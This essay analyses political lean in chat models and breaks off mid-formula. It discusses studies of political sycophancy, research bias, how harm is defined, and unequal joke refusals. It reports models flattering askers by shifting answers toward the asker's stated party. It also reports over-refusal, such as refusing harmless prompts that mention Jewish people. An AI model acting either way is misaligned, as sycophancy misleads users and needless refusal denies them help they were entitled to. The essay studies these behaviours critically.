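Törnberg and Schimmel tested this idea in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, a political typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, and a large set of questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. Each model first answered 1,643 questions with no description of the asker. It then answered 587 of them under six conditions, one of which again gave no description. The six models gave 30,990 responses in all.

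The measure for the survey questions was the distance between the model's answer and those of Democrats and Republicans. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes is 0.2 from Democrats and 0.7 from Republicans, so it counts as closer to Democrats. The table gives the results for the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most. The two partisan preambles began "As a progressive Democrat" and "As a conservative Republican", and both continued "I want your view on the following question".

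| Asker | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats, range across the six models |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was described as a conservative Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 points, and all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. The shares for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fell furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved only halfway to the centre. When the asker was described as a university researcher auditing AI models, the shares stayed within 5 points of those with no description.

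By the study's distance measure, answers moved about eight times as far towards the conservative asker as towards the progressive one. All six models showed this asymmetry, but its size depends on the measure. Measured by share of questions, the progressive cue moved the models by 10 to 17 points, which is well over an eighth of the movement the conservative cue produced. The distance measure can miss a move to the left because it counts only movement towards the answers of actual Democrats. Suppose 40% of Democrats strongly support a policy, 40% support it, 15% oppose it and 5% strongly oppose it. A model that changes its answer from "support" to "strongly support" has moved left, but its average distance from Democrats rises from 0.65 to 0.85 steps. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of using one, the models' average movement towards Democrats was about zero, which makes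 the eight-to-one ratio unreliable.

The results are hard to explain by a fixed partisan ideology, since a committed partisan would not change sides on most questions because of one clause about the asker. They are just as hard to explain by deference to experts and avoidance of harm, because the asker's party changes neither what experts think nor who gets hurt. But the 500 questions were chosen for how much they divide the parties, and experts have no answer to many of them. A model might adopt a conservative's view on gun rights and still tell the same person that vaccines don't cause autism. Separate results for questions with and without an expert consensus would show whether models still defer to experts when the asker changes.

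### Where the default lean comes from

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the asymmetry to a ceiling effect, since a model that already answers like a Democrat has little room to move left and plenty to move right. They also argue that the models were already tailoring their answers to an asker presumed to want left-coded ones. As evidence, they report that models with a stronger default lean moved further right for the conservative (r = 0.80) and less far left for the progressive (r = −0.79). In their view, a real ideological commitment should make a model shift less in response to the opposing cue.

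These correlations are weak evidence. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about zero to 0.98. The calculation also partly guarantees the result, because the default score is used twice, once as the lean and again as the starting point of the shift. If B is a model's default score and C its score with a conservative asker, and the two are unrelated but equally variable, then

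$$\text{corr}(B,\; B - C) = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_C^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Törnberg and Schimmel's measures are slightly more complicated, but they overlap in the same way. The correlations would also be high if the models simply followed the preamble. Suppose every model treated it as an instruction to write like a conservative and ended up at the same point. The models that started further left would then have moved further, and the correlation would be 1.

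Some obedience of this kind seems likely. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites researchers who distinguish "I am" statements about the user from "You are" instructions that give the model a role. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is worded as the first kind, but a model could easily read it as a request for a conservative's answer. Models also tend to exaggerate how far apart the parties are, according to *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), which might explain why some of them moved so far. But Törnberg and Schimmel also tested askers who introduced themselves as researchers at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. These introductions, which are much harder to mistake for an instruction to play a role, produced the same pattern on a smaller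 scale. So the models seem to adapt to the asker, though probably by less than the main results suggest.

A ceiling also doesn't explain why the default answers are near it. A model with its own left-wing lean and a tendency to please people would show the same asymmetry. To find out what politics the models attribute to an asker by default, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked each model which answer the asker wanted to hear, then asked for the model's own answer. The models named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time when the asker wasn't described, 87% when the asker was progressive, and 19% when the asker was conservative.

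The 75% may arise simply because a model assumes that the asker wants the answer it was going to give anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models describe the likely asker. In 94% of the descriptions, this was a researcher, pollster or similar figure. The average rating was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre, so the models weren't describing an obvious progressive.

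Another test provides stronger evidence against accommodation as the main source of the lean. If models lean left because they take the asker for an academic, they should lean less when someone else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 30 questions with the asker presented as an "ordinary American", a retiree filling in a survey or a student doing civics homework.

| Asker | Average change in distance from Democrats |
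|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 |
| Retiree | +0.032 |
| Student | −0.008 |
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |

Presenting the asker as an ordinary American moved the answers less than a tenth as far as presenting the asker as a conservative. GPT-5 was an exception, with its distance from Democrats rising from 0.172 to 0.315, while DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly closer to them. Most of the models therefore showed the lean even when the asker did not appear to be an academic.

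The three shares in the main experiment allow a rough estimate of how much of the lean could be accommodation. Let *b* be the part of the lean that doesn't depend on the asker, and let U be +1 for a progressive asker, −1 for a conservative and 0 for someone with no apparent politics. If *p* is the share of questions on which a model is closer to Democrats, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + uU$$

The midpoints of the published ranges are 89% for the progressive asker and 28.5% for the conservative, which give *b* ≈ 0.59 and *u* ≈ 1.51. An asker without apparent politics should then get answers closer to Democrats on about 64% of the questions. The default midpoint is 73.5%, which corresponds to a U of about 0.29, so the models answered an unknown asker as if they were mildly progressive. On this scale, accommodation would account for a little over 40% of the default lean.

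The estimate assumes that the two partisan cues are equally strong and affect the answers in the same way. The results for the ordinary American suggest that accommodation plays a smaller role. Either way, accommodation explains only part of the lean, and the rest could come from the two norms, a partisan preference or both.

### How much ChatGPT adapts to real users

Most users don't state their party before asking a question, but a model may be able to infer it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred people's political views from their earlier conversations, and those people tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate. With memory switched on, ChatGPT could therefore adapt to users' politics even when their questions don't mention politics.

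In its pre-election study of ChatGPT users, Princeton CITP put the same questions to each person's account twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated the slant of every answer without information about which setting had produced it. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They were at least one point closer to that party on a seven-point scale 19% of the time, and at least one point further away 14% of the time.

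This effect is far smaller than the reversals Törnberg and Schimmel found, although the two studies use different scales. It is also much more symmetrical. Answers to Democrats moved left by 0.11 standard deviations and answers to Republicans moved right by 0.08, though the second figure is not statistically clear on its own. If ChatGPT already treated an unknown user as a progressive, answers to Democrats should hardly have changed. Both studies may be right, because a written answer can always emphasise one side a little more, whereas a model that has already chosen the most left-coded option on a questionnaire can't move further left. The Princeton study covers only one company's app.

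### Whether pleasing an academic counts as deference to experts

Someone who thinks the lean comes down to deference and harm avoidance could try to explain Törnberg and Schimmel's result the same way. The models usually treat an unknown asker as a researcher or pollster, so if they give the answer such a person would favour, perhaps they are deferring to experts.

But a pollster who asks whether abortion should be legal isn't reporting a scientific or institutional consensus, and may have no expertise on abortion at all. A model that guesses the pollster's opinion and repeats it is deferring to that person's presumed taste rather than to expertise. The think-tank results also suggest that the models responded more to the asker's apparent politics than to their profession, since introducing the asker as a Heritage Foundation researcher moved the answers to the right.

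A weaker version of the reply seems more plausible. Fulay and colleagues' result on labour unions may reflect a link between academic style and left-coded opinions. That link could also affect answers to formal, survey-like questions, without the model guessing what the asker wants. But on questions like abortion, the model would still be repeating academics' opinions without any expert finding behind them.

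A question about economics could test whether a model defers to expertise or merely associates academics with the left. Suppose a user says she is a professor of economics and asks for the model's view on rent control. The model should express economists' usual doubts about the policy if it defers to expertise, but favour rent control more than it would with an ordinary tenant if it merely makes that association. Repeating the test with a professor who describes herself as a conservative would show whether her politics or her field has more influence on the answer.

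## Whether expert consensus and harm avoidance are politically neutral

Even if chat models did nothing except follow experts and avoid harm, a conservative could object that most experts are on the left and that the left has largely decided what counts as harm. If so, the two norms are *politically loaded*, meaning that their content, or the way people apply them, already takes a side in a political dispute. A norm can be only partly loaded. Within harm avoidance, for example, a rule against demeaning people might take a side between Democrats and Republicans, while a rule against helping people build bombs does not.

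Critics of expert consensus tend to conflate three complaints: that researchers' politics distort their findings, that accepting any finding involves a judgment about which mistakes are worse, and that no finding by itself implies a policy. Studies can test whether politics distorts findings. The points about mistakes and policies would hold even if every researcher were indifferent to politics.

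### The politics of researchers

*How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of American academics for Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes a wider range of views in universities. Nearly all of the studies found more academics on the left than on the right, but the ratio ranged from 2:1 to 82:1. The most rigorous surveys found some of the smallest imbalances. One of them, with over 20,000 respondents in 2016–17, found that 60% of full-time undergraduate teachers at four-year institutions were on the left, 28% in the middle and 12% on the right.

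The imbalance varies a great deal by field. Shaw and Siddiqi give these figures from a study of voter registration at top-ranked universities:

| Field | Registered Democrats per registered Republican |
|---|---|
| Anthropology | 42.2 |
| Sociology | 27 |
| English | 26.8 |
| Biology | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 5.5 |
| Chemistry | 4.5 |
| Economics | 3 |

Ratios of Democrats to Republicans among faculty leave out everyone who belongs to neither party. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched salary records from 33 state flagship universities to voter files. At the average university, 41% of the faculty were Democrats, 12% were Republicans, 18% were non-partisan and 29% weren't registered. That is about 3.4 Democrats per Republican, but the ratio covers only 53% of the faculty.

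The complaint about researchers' politics is therefore weakest for economics, which supplies many of the findings relevant to tax, trade and wages, and stronger for anthropology and sociology, whose findings matter more for questions about race, gender and immigration.

However, researchers' politics do not necessarily show in their work. Baum and colleagues compared the descriptions of about 435,000 course sections at one large flagship university and found that Democratic instructors did not include left-leaning topics more often than others who taught the same course. Course descriptions are very different from research findings, so this is only mildly reassuring.

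### Whether politics affects the findings

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) is the best-known direct test. It reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

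Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' estimates, after adjusting for discipline, statistical skill, experience and team size. This is about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. Most of the gap came from combinations of five design choices, such as whether to count immigrants already in a country or those arriving each year. Other researchers scored the designs without knowing whose they were, and gave the moderate teams the highest scores and the pro-immigration teams the lowest.

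The finding is disputed. Without the adjustments the gap is only 0.033, and just nine teams counted as anti-immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With those estimates included, the effect is no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions.

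Each side also tried many other regressions. Borjas and Breznau report an effect that is significant by a lenient standard in 88% of 883 variants. A blog post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in any of their 81 variants. The effect of ideology remains uncertain, but the dispute is fairly good evidence that defensible choices of method can change a result.

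Even if the effect is real, it would distort the average of the field much less than it distorts a single team's result. Compared with the moderate teams, the 31 pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 higher and the nine anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. Giving each team equal weight, their combined effect on the average is

$$\frac{31 \times 0.027 - 9 \times 0.057}{71} \approx 0.005$$

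If the nine anti-immigration teams had been moderate instead, the shift would have been about 0.012. This is still small but more than twice as large, because no opposite error would offset it. In a City Journal article about the study, Borjas and Breznau advise readers to look at many teams' results rather than one, but warn that the consensus itself can be biased.

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) provide a second test in *Political Language in Economics*. They measured politics using campaign donations and petition signatures, trained a program to predict economists' politics from phrases in their articles, and compared the predictions with the estimates those economists had published.

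One of the estimates is the elasticity ε, which measures how strongly the taxable income of top earners responds to tax. A standard formula converts it into an optimal top tax rate:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + 1.5\,\varepsilon}$$

An elasticity of about 0.20 gives a rate of 77%, and one of about 0.44 gives 60%. According to Jelveh and colleagues, this is the difference between the most left-wing and the most right-wing authors in that literature. Even 60% is far above the current top federal income tax rate of 37%, so a model that applied this formula to either group's estimate would probably count as left-leaning on an American political quiz.

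The correlation doesn't prove that politics shaped the estimates. An economist who finds that taxes do a lot of damage may become more conservative as a result, although Jelveh and colleagues reduced this problem by predicting politics from earlier papers. Also, given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist, their program correctly identifies which is which only about 70% of the time. But estimates with no bearing on policy showed essentially no correlation with predicted politics, as one would expect if political preferences were involved.

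Evidence about how researchers judge each other's work is more direct, because it comes from randomised experiments. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which psychologists reviewed manuscripts that differed only in whether student activists had higher or lower wellbeing. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher wellbeing. In a more recent Norwegian experiment, researchers judged the same study design more favourably when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

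Honest researchers can also produce a tilt by checking surprising results more carefully. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment on applicants for research jobs, which varied whether a simple coding mistake led to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were 20% more likely to notice the mistake if the result was unexpected. Suppose a field makes 100 errors in each direction and catches 50 of those that fit its expectations but 60 of those that don't. That leaves 50 errors that support what the field already believed and 40 that contradict it. If most of the field shares a political outlook, some of its expectations will be political.

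### Reasons to follow a field that leans

When economists who vote differently give the same answer, their votes probably don't explain it. In 2013, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl found no liberal–conservative divide in a panel of leading economists' answers to policy questions, though Jelveh and colleagues did find a correlation between those answers and the economists' politics. The profession's consensus against rent control and tariffs also suggests that its views don't simply follow party lines. Democrats outnumber Republicans among economists, yet many Democrats support rent control, and free trade was the more Republican position when economists reached their consensus against tariffs.

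Researchers can also correct each other. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity belongs to scientific communities more than to individuals. In her view, a community is objective to the extent that its members can criticise each other publicly, respond to criticism, share some standards and take qualified critics seriously whoever they are. The reply to Borjas and Breznau within months of publication is an example of such criticism.

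But this works only if someone in the field doubts the assumption. In one survey that Shaw and Siddiqi cite, 12.9% of economists placed themselves on the right, compared with less than 1% of anthropologists. Longino's argument therefore gives more reason to trust a consensus in economics than one in anthropology, at least on questions where left and right start from different assumptions.

A source can also be biased and still be the best one available. Suppose experts answer 80 of 100 factual questions correctly, and 15 of their 20 errors favour the left. A politically unbiased source answers only 60 correctly, and its 40 errors are split evenly between left and right. A model that follows the experts will have a net lean of 10 errors to the left, while one that follows the unbiased source will have none. But the model that follows the experts makes fewer errors in both directions, with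 15 favouring the left instead of 20 and 5 favouring the right instead of 20. A user who wants correct answers should prefer it. A developer could do better by learning where the experts' errors tend to fall, but shifting every expert answer to the right would spoil many of the 80 correct ones.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A company should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

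Consider a solvent that may cause cancer. Let *F* be the cost of restricting it if it is in fact safe, and *M* the cost of leaving it on sale if it is in fact dangerous. Restricting it has the lower expected cost if the probability *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Someone who thinks that missing a real carcinogen is four times as bad as restricting a safe product will favor restricting a solvent once the probability that it causes cancer exceeds 20%. Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad will wait until the probability exceeds 50%. If both estimate the probability at 30%, they will disagree about whether to treat the solvent as dangerous even though they agree about the evidence. American liberals are generally more willing than conservatives to accept regulation to protect health or the environment, so the choice of threshold can itself be associated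 with the left or the right.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report that the probability is, say, 30% and let others decide. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that researchers also make the same kind of judgment earlier, while producing the data. Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours lowers the risk of missing a danger but raises the risk that a false alarm leads to regulation. The final probability depends on such decisions, even if the person reporting it has no political aim.

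Jeffrey's advice is still useful for chat models. A model that gives an estimate such as "about 30%, depending on how you count the doubtful cases" leaves most of the value judgment to the user. If it repeats an agency's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", it also adopts the agency's threshold, and agencies differ. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has judged it unlikely to cause cancer. They differ partly because the WHO agency assesses whether a substance *can* cause cancer, while the EPA assesses whether it is likely to at realistic exposures.

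### From a finding to a policy

People often say that climate science supports a carbon tax. Written out, the argument looks something like this:

1. Carbon emissions warm the climate, and further warming will cause serious damage.
2. A carbon tax would reduce emissions.
3. Therefore, the government should introduce a carbon tax.

Climate scientists can establish the first premise, and economists can give the second a good deal of support. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because both premises describe what happens and the conclusion is about what the government *should* do. The argument needs a further premise, such as "the government should adopt a policy if the damage it prevents is worth more than it costs", and a way to compare damage to future people with costs to present ones.

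Whether a carbon tax seems worthwhile can depend on how its present cost is compared with future damage. Economists discount future damage at a yearly rate. Damage of $100 billion a century from now is worth about $37 billion today at 1% a year but only $2 billion at 4%. If preventing it costs $10 billion now, the benefit exceeds the cost only at the lower rate. The rate depends partly on facts, including how much richer people are likely to become, and partly on how much weight future people's interests should have. Someone could accept all the climate science and still reject the tax because they give those interests less weight, prefer other measures, or object to the government taking on this role.

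The formula for the top tax rate also contains a value judgment, one that is easy to miss. It assumes that an extra dollar in the hands of a top earner has no social value compared with a dollar of public revenue. If it has a relative value of *g*, the formula becomes

$$\tau = \frac{1-g}{1-g+1.5\,\varepsilon}$$

With the average published elasticity of 0.31, the recommended rate is 68% if *g* = 0 and 52% if *g* = 0.5. This change in values moves the rate by 16 points, about as much as the 17-point difference between the most left-wing and most right-wing authors' estimates. Correcting any political bias in the estimates would not settle which *g* to use.

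Experts can still agree on a policy across party lines. In 2019 former chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers under presidents of both parties signed a public statement in favour of a carbon tax. Their agreement is a good reason to think the tax would reduce emissions cheaply. It also shows that they share the values needed to support the tax, but their training gives them no special authority over how much future generations should count.

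Deference to experts is least politically loaded on factual claims that people of different politics have tested, such as the cause of recent warming or the effect of a tariff on prices. It can take a side when a model repeats a verdict of "safe" or "proven" and people disagree about the threshold for that verdict. Policy advice always involves a value judgment, though not necessarily a left-wing one. Economists' usual case for free trade, for example, often gives total income more weight than the livelihoods of particular workers. A researcher coding which answer experts support can count "a carbon tax would reduce emissions" as an expert answer, but shouldn't count "the United States should have a carbon tax" unless the question states the goal and how to weigh the costs.

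### Whether both sides care about harm

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's work on moral foundations implies that telling a model to minimise harm already favours the left. Both sides care about harm, but conservatives consider other concerns, such as loyalty, nearly as important, and the model would ignore these. If a conservative objected to burning the flag because it is disloyal, the model would give no weight to the objection.

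The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks that this misdescribes conservatives. He and his colleagues argue that people of all political views judge an act wrong when they think someone is harming a vulnerable victim. People who condemn flag burning may believe that it hurts soldiers' families or weakens the country. Liberals and conservatives disagree because they have different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable.

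Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues developed a measure of these assumptions, covering the environment, marginalised groups, powerful people such as business leaders and the police, and sacred things such as God and the Bible. Liberals saw the environment and marginalised groups as very vulnerable and the powerful as hardly vulnerable. Conservatives saw people as more equally vulnerable, and saw sacred things as more vulnerable than liberals did. These assumptions helped explain disagreement about issues including abortion, immigration and policing.

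If Gray is right, the word "harm" doesn't favour either side until somebody specifies the victims. A developer could then make a harm rule more balanced by widening the list of recognised victims, for example to include police officers, fetuses and religious believers alongside immigrants and transgender people. If Graham, Haidt and Nosek are right, that wouldn't be enough, because some conservative objections aren't about harm at all. Psychologists haven't settled the dispute, which is partly about definitions, since a researcher who counts damage to a tradition as harm can redescribe almost any moral objection in Gray's terms.

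Both accounts also leave open how to weigh harms against each other, the problem that arose with assisted dying. Two people can agree that a border policy hurts both migrants and low-paid workers, yet reach opposite conclusions about the policy because one thinks the migrants are far more vulnerable.

### The widening of harm

The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that psychologists had gradually broadened several concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. He called this *concept creep*. Some concepts came to cover both new kinds of cases and milder ones. "Bullying", for example, spread from the playground to the workplace and the internet. Researchers originally used the word only for intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger person against a weaker one, but later users relaxed each condition. "Trauma" once meant a physical injury. It later came to mean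 an extreme event outside normal experience, and now often refers to much more ordinary events.

According to Haslam, a broader concept of abuse can bring help to people who used to be ignored, but it can also make people see themselves as damaged or treat minor offences as serious. He and his colleagues later found that liberals tend to hold broader concepts of harm than conservatives.

This matters for chat models because developers write the rules, and raters apply them, using the current meanings of words. Someone who wrote "avoid harmful content" with threats and incitement in mind could get a model that also avoids jokes and blunt generalisations, because raters now think of those as harmful. The application of the rule would have moved towards the side with the broader concept of harm, even though its wording was the same. A developer can limit the problem by naming specific injuries,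 because the meaning of "don't help anyone plan an assault" has changed much less than that of "don't say anything harmful".

### Exchanging the groups

One way to test whether a harm rule is neutral is to change only the group named in a request. If a model will mock men but not women, its decision depends partly on which group the joke is about.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, wrote 80 templates asking for a joke by one kind of person about another, with both friendly and hostile purposes. They tested 33 identities on five models, for a total of 48,400 requests. If RR(A→B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, the gap for a pair is

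$$\left|RR(A \rightarrow B) - RR(B \rightarrow A)\right|$$

The table gives these gaps in percentage points. In every pair, the models refused more often when the joke was about the group named first.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
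| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Janitor, software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

In one example, a request for an Asian speaker's joke attacking a White person as stupid produced a joke, but the reverse request was refused. Kim and colleagues compare the pattern to the idea that comedians may "punch up" at the powerful but shouldn't "punch down". On average, the four models other than Grok refused 73% of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60% of requests for a Muslim's joke about a Christian.

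These pairs have the largest gaps in their categories, so typical gaps are smaller. Not every gap is politically loaded, since many conservatives would also think it worse for an able-bodied person to mock a disabled person than the reverse. Americans disagree more sharply about whether the same insult is worse when its target is Black or female, so those gaps are most likely to favour a political side.

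Kim and colleagues also asked the models to judge the intentions of people telling jokes. The researchers attributed the same joke to different speakers and scored the models' answers from −1 for benign to +1 for malicious. Even when the joke didn't mention any group, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.198 higher when a White person told it to a Black person than when the roles were reversed. Grok showed this asymmetry too, and its average gap for such jokes (0.125) was larger than GPT-4o's (0.100) or Gemini's (0.074), although it had refused requests much more evenly than either. So rules about refusal may explain the uneven refusals, while the uneven judgments of intent may come from how people write about these groups. The comparison between the two tasks is imperfect, because Kim and colleagues used a different version of Grok for this one.

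*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a larger audit, tested 21 open models, mostly small or older ones, and measured how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses often doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, and an older Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Mentions of the group trigger such refusals, which do little to benefit its members.

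Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. This gap wouldn't be expected if models simply followed a left-wing ranking of groups, since the American left also counts disabled people as vulnerable. But their most striking figure, harmful answers to 9% of prompts about mental disability, comes from Airavata, an Indian model that also did badly on other tests. The large commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested were particularly protective of disabled people.

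Neither study compared Democrats with Republicans, which would be the most relevant comparison here. But in early 2023, Rozado found that OpenAI's moderation system, which flags hateful text, was more likely to flag an insult about liberals than the same insult about conservatives. Around the same time, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. Later tests with matched political prompts, such as Anthropic's, mostly measure how fully a model argues each side, so they don't show whether insults about the two groups are still treated differently. The models in the joke study are older than those people use now, but the same templates could easily be rerun on current models with parties added to the list.

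### Unequal protection and unequal risk

One possible defence of unequal refusals is that the risks are unequal. In FBI statistics, anti-Black offences are the largest category of racial hate crime and anti-Jewish offences the largest category of religious hate crime, although both groups are small minorities. If a hostile joke about a Black person is more likely to contribute to harassment or violence than the same joke about a White person, a model that treats the two differently is applying the same standard to different risks, as doctors do when they screen high-risk patients more often.

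This defence explains some of the gaps better than others. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap between skinny and fat people was 27.5 points, compared with 16.3 points between Black and White people. If refusals followed the risk of violence, we would expect the racial gap to be larger. But the racial gap could be smaller because a model that refuses nearly all racial jokes has little room to treat the two groups differently, so the overall refusal rates matter too.

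Risk is also a weak explanation for how models react to the speaker's identity. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the request specified a straight speaker than when it didn't specify one. The likely harm to bisexual people doesn't change that much with a fictional speaker's sexuality, although a published joke might hurt more coming from an outsider. Kim and colleagues think the models treat identity as a sign of bad intentions in such cases.

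A proper test of the defence would check whether refusals follow independent estimates of the risk to each group. The result would depend on which risks the researcher counted. Counting hate crimes would justify more protection for some groups, while counting all assaults, suicides or deaths at work would, on several of these measures, class men as vulnerable too.

Swapping the groups named in a prompt isn't a neutral test either. It counts treatment as equal only if the same words get the same response, whichever group they mention. That is close to the conservative view in Womick and Gray's research that people are about equally vulnerable. A test that adjusted for risk would be closer to the liberal view. Researchers can report both results, but they can't choose between them without taking a position on whether some groups are more vulnerable than others.

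Harm avoidance is least politically loaded when the harm is serious and specific, as when a model refuses to help with poisoning or assault, because both sides mostly agree on who the victim is and what counts as harm. Rules about demeaning language are more loaded, since people have to choose which groups to protect and how mild an offence can be and still count. Advice about public policy is the most loaded, because nearly every option hurts somebody and the model's recommendation depends on whose losses it weights most heavily.

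## Whether a politically loaded norm makes a model partisan

People could agree that deference to experts and avoidance of harm produce the whole lean, and that both norms are partly loaded, and still disagree about what to call the result. Some would say that the models have no bias because they only follow sound norms, much as a doctor who recommends vaccines isn't campaigning for anyone. Others would call it indirect political bias, because somebody chose norms that favour the left and the model applies them. Still others could hold that the lean is both political and justified, because the values behind it are right.

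If partisan ideology is a disposition to favour one side beyond what a model's other norms explain, a model that only followed the norms of deferring to experts and avoiding harm would not be partisan, though the people who chose those norms might be. Similarly, a clerk who applies an election law in the same way to every voter isn't partisan, even if legislators wrote the law to hurt the other party. But a rule such as "agree with the Democrats" can't count as one of the other norms, or no model could be partisan under this definition.

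Whether developers chose a norm for political reasons depends on whether they would keep it if it began to favour the other side. If new research convinced economists that minimum wages destroy many jobs, would OpenAI still want its models to agree with economists? Outsiders can't run that test, but the companies' statements are some evidence. Hagendorff quotes Meta, which acknowledged in 2025 that leading models "historically have leaned left" and said it aimed to remove bias from its own. A company that had adopted its norms to produce that lean probably wouldn't announce a plan to remove it, although political pressure may also have prompted the announcement.

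### Hagendorff's argument

Hagendorff gives a full defence of the view that the lean is political and justified, although he objects to calling it a bias. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train aligned models to be harmless and honest.
2. These aims agree with progressive moral principles.
3. Right-wing positions conflict with these aims more often than left-wing positions do.
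4. Aligned models must therefore lean left.

The first premise is true but incomplete. Hagendorff starts from the usual aims of making models harmless, helpful and honest, but leaves helpfulness out of the argument. Helpfulness matters here because a conservative preparing for a debate needs a model that can argue a conservative case well. Companies also have other aims. Anthropic asks Claude for balanced information on politics, and OpenAI's Model Spec has endorsed intellectual freedom since February 2025. Hagendorff lists free speech among the conservative values that alignment omits or plays down, which is hard to reconcile with the Model Spec.

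He supports the second premise partly with psychological studies in which liberals were on average more open to new ideas, more comfortable with ambiguity and more likely to question their first intuition, while manipulative tendencies were more common on the right. Even if all these findings are correct, they describe people rather than policies, and both open-minded people and cynics can support good or harmful policies. We can't tell whether single-payer health care would prevent more harm than the alternatives from the average personality of the people who favour it.

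Hagendorff's evidence on governments is more relevant. He cites research linking left-leaning governments to lower military spending, less inequality and higher spending on schools. In the United States, he links liberal state policies to longer lives and Republican dominance to higher carbon emissions. Most of this evidence is correlational, and he presents some of it as tentative. States that elect Democrats differ from other states in income, education and industry, which also affect health and emissions. He also doesn't compare governments on crime, inflation or economic growth, and some of the outcomes he does use are goals of the left. Lower military spending avoids harm only if it doesn't make an attack more likely, and hawks and doves disagree largely about whether it does.

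Hagendorff's main examples for the third premise are denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness, which he says are more prevalent on the far right. An honest model will contradict both. But these examples have little bearing on conservative positions on taxes, school vouchers or the death penalty, and an honest answer sometimes favours the right, as on rent control. On harm, Hagendorff writes that a conservative might want a model to put loyalty or tradition first even if that made it less harmless "in the liberal sense". That qualification weakens his argument, because it implies that "harmless" has other senses, and a model could be harmless in one of those without leaning left.

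Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. Let *d* be the share of political questions on which honesty and harmlessness allow only one side's answer, and *q* the share of those on which that answer is the left's. If the model presents both sides of everything else, the gap between its left-only and right-only answers is

$$dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1)$$

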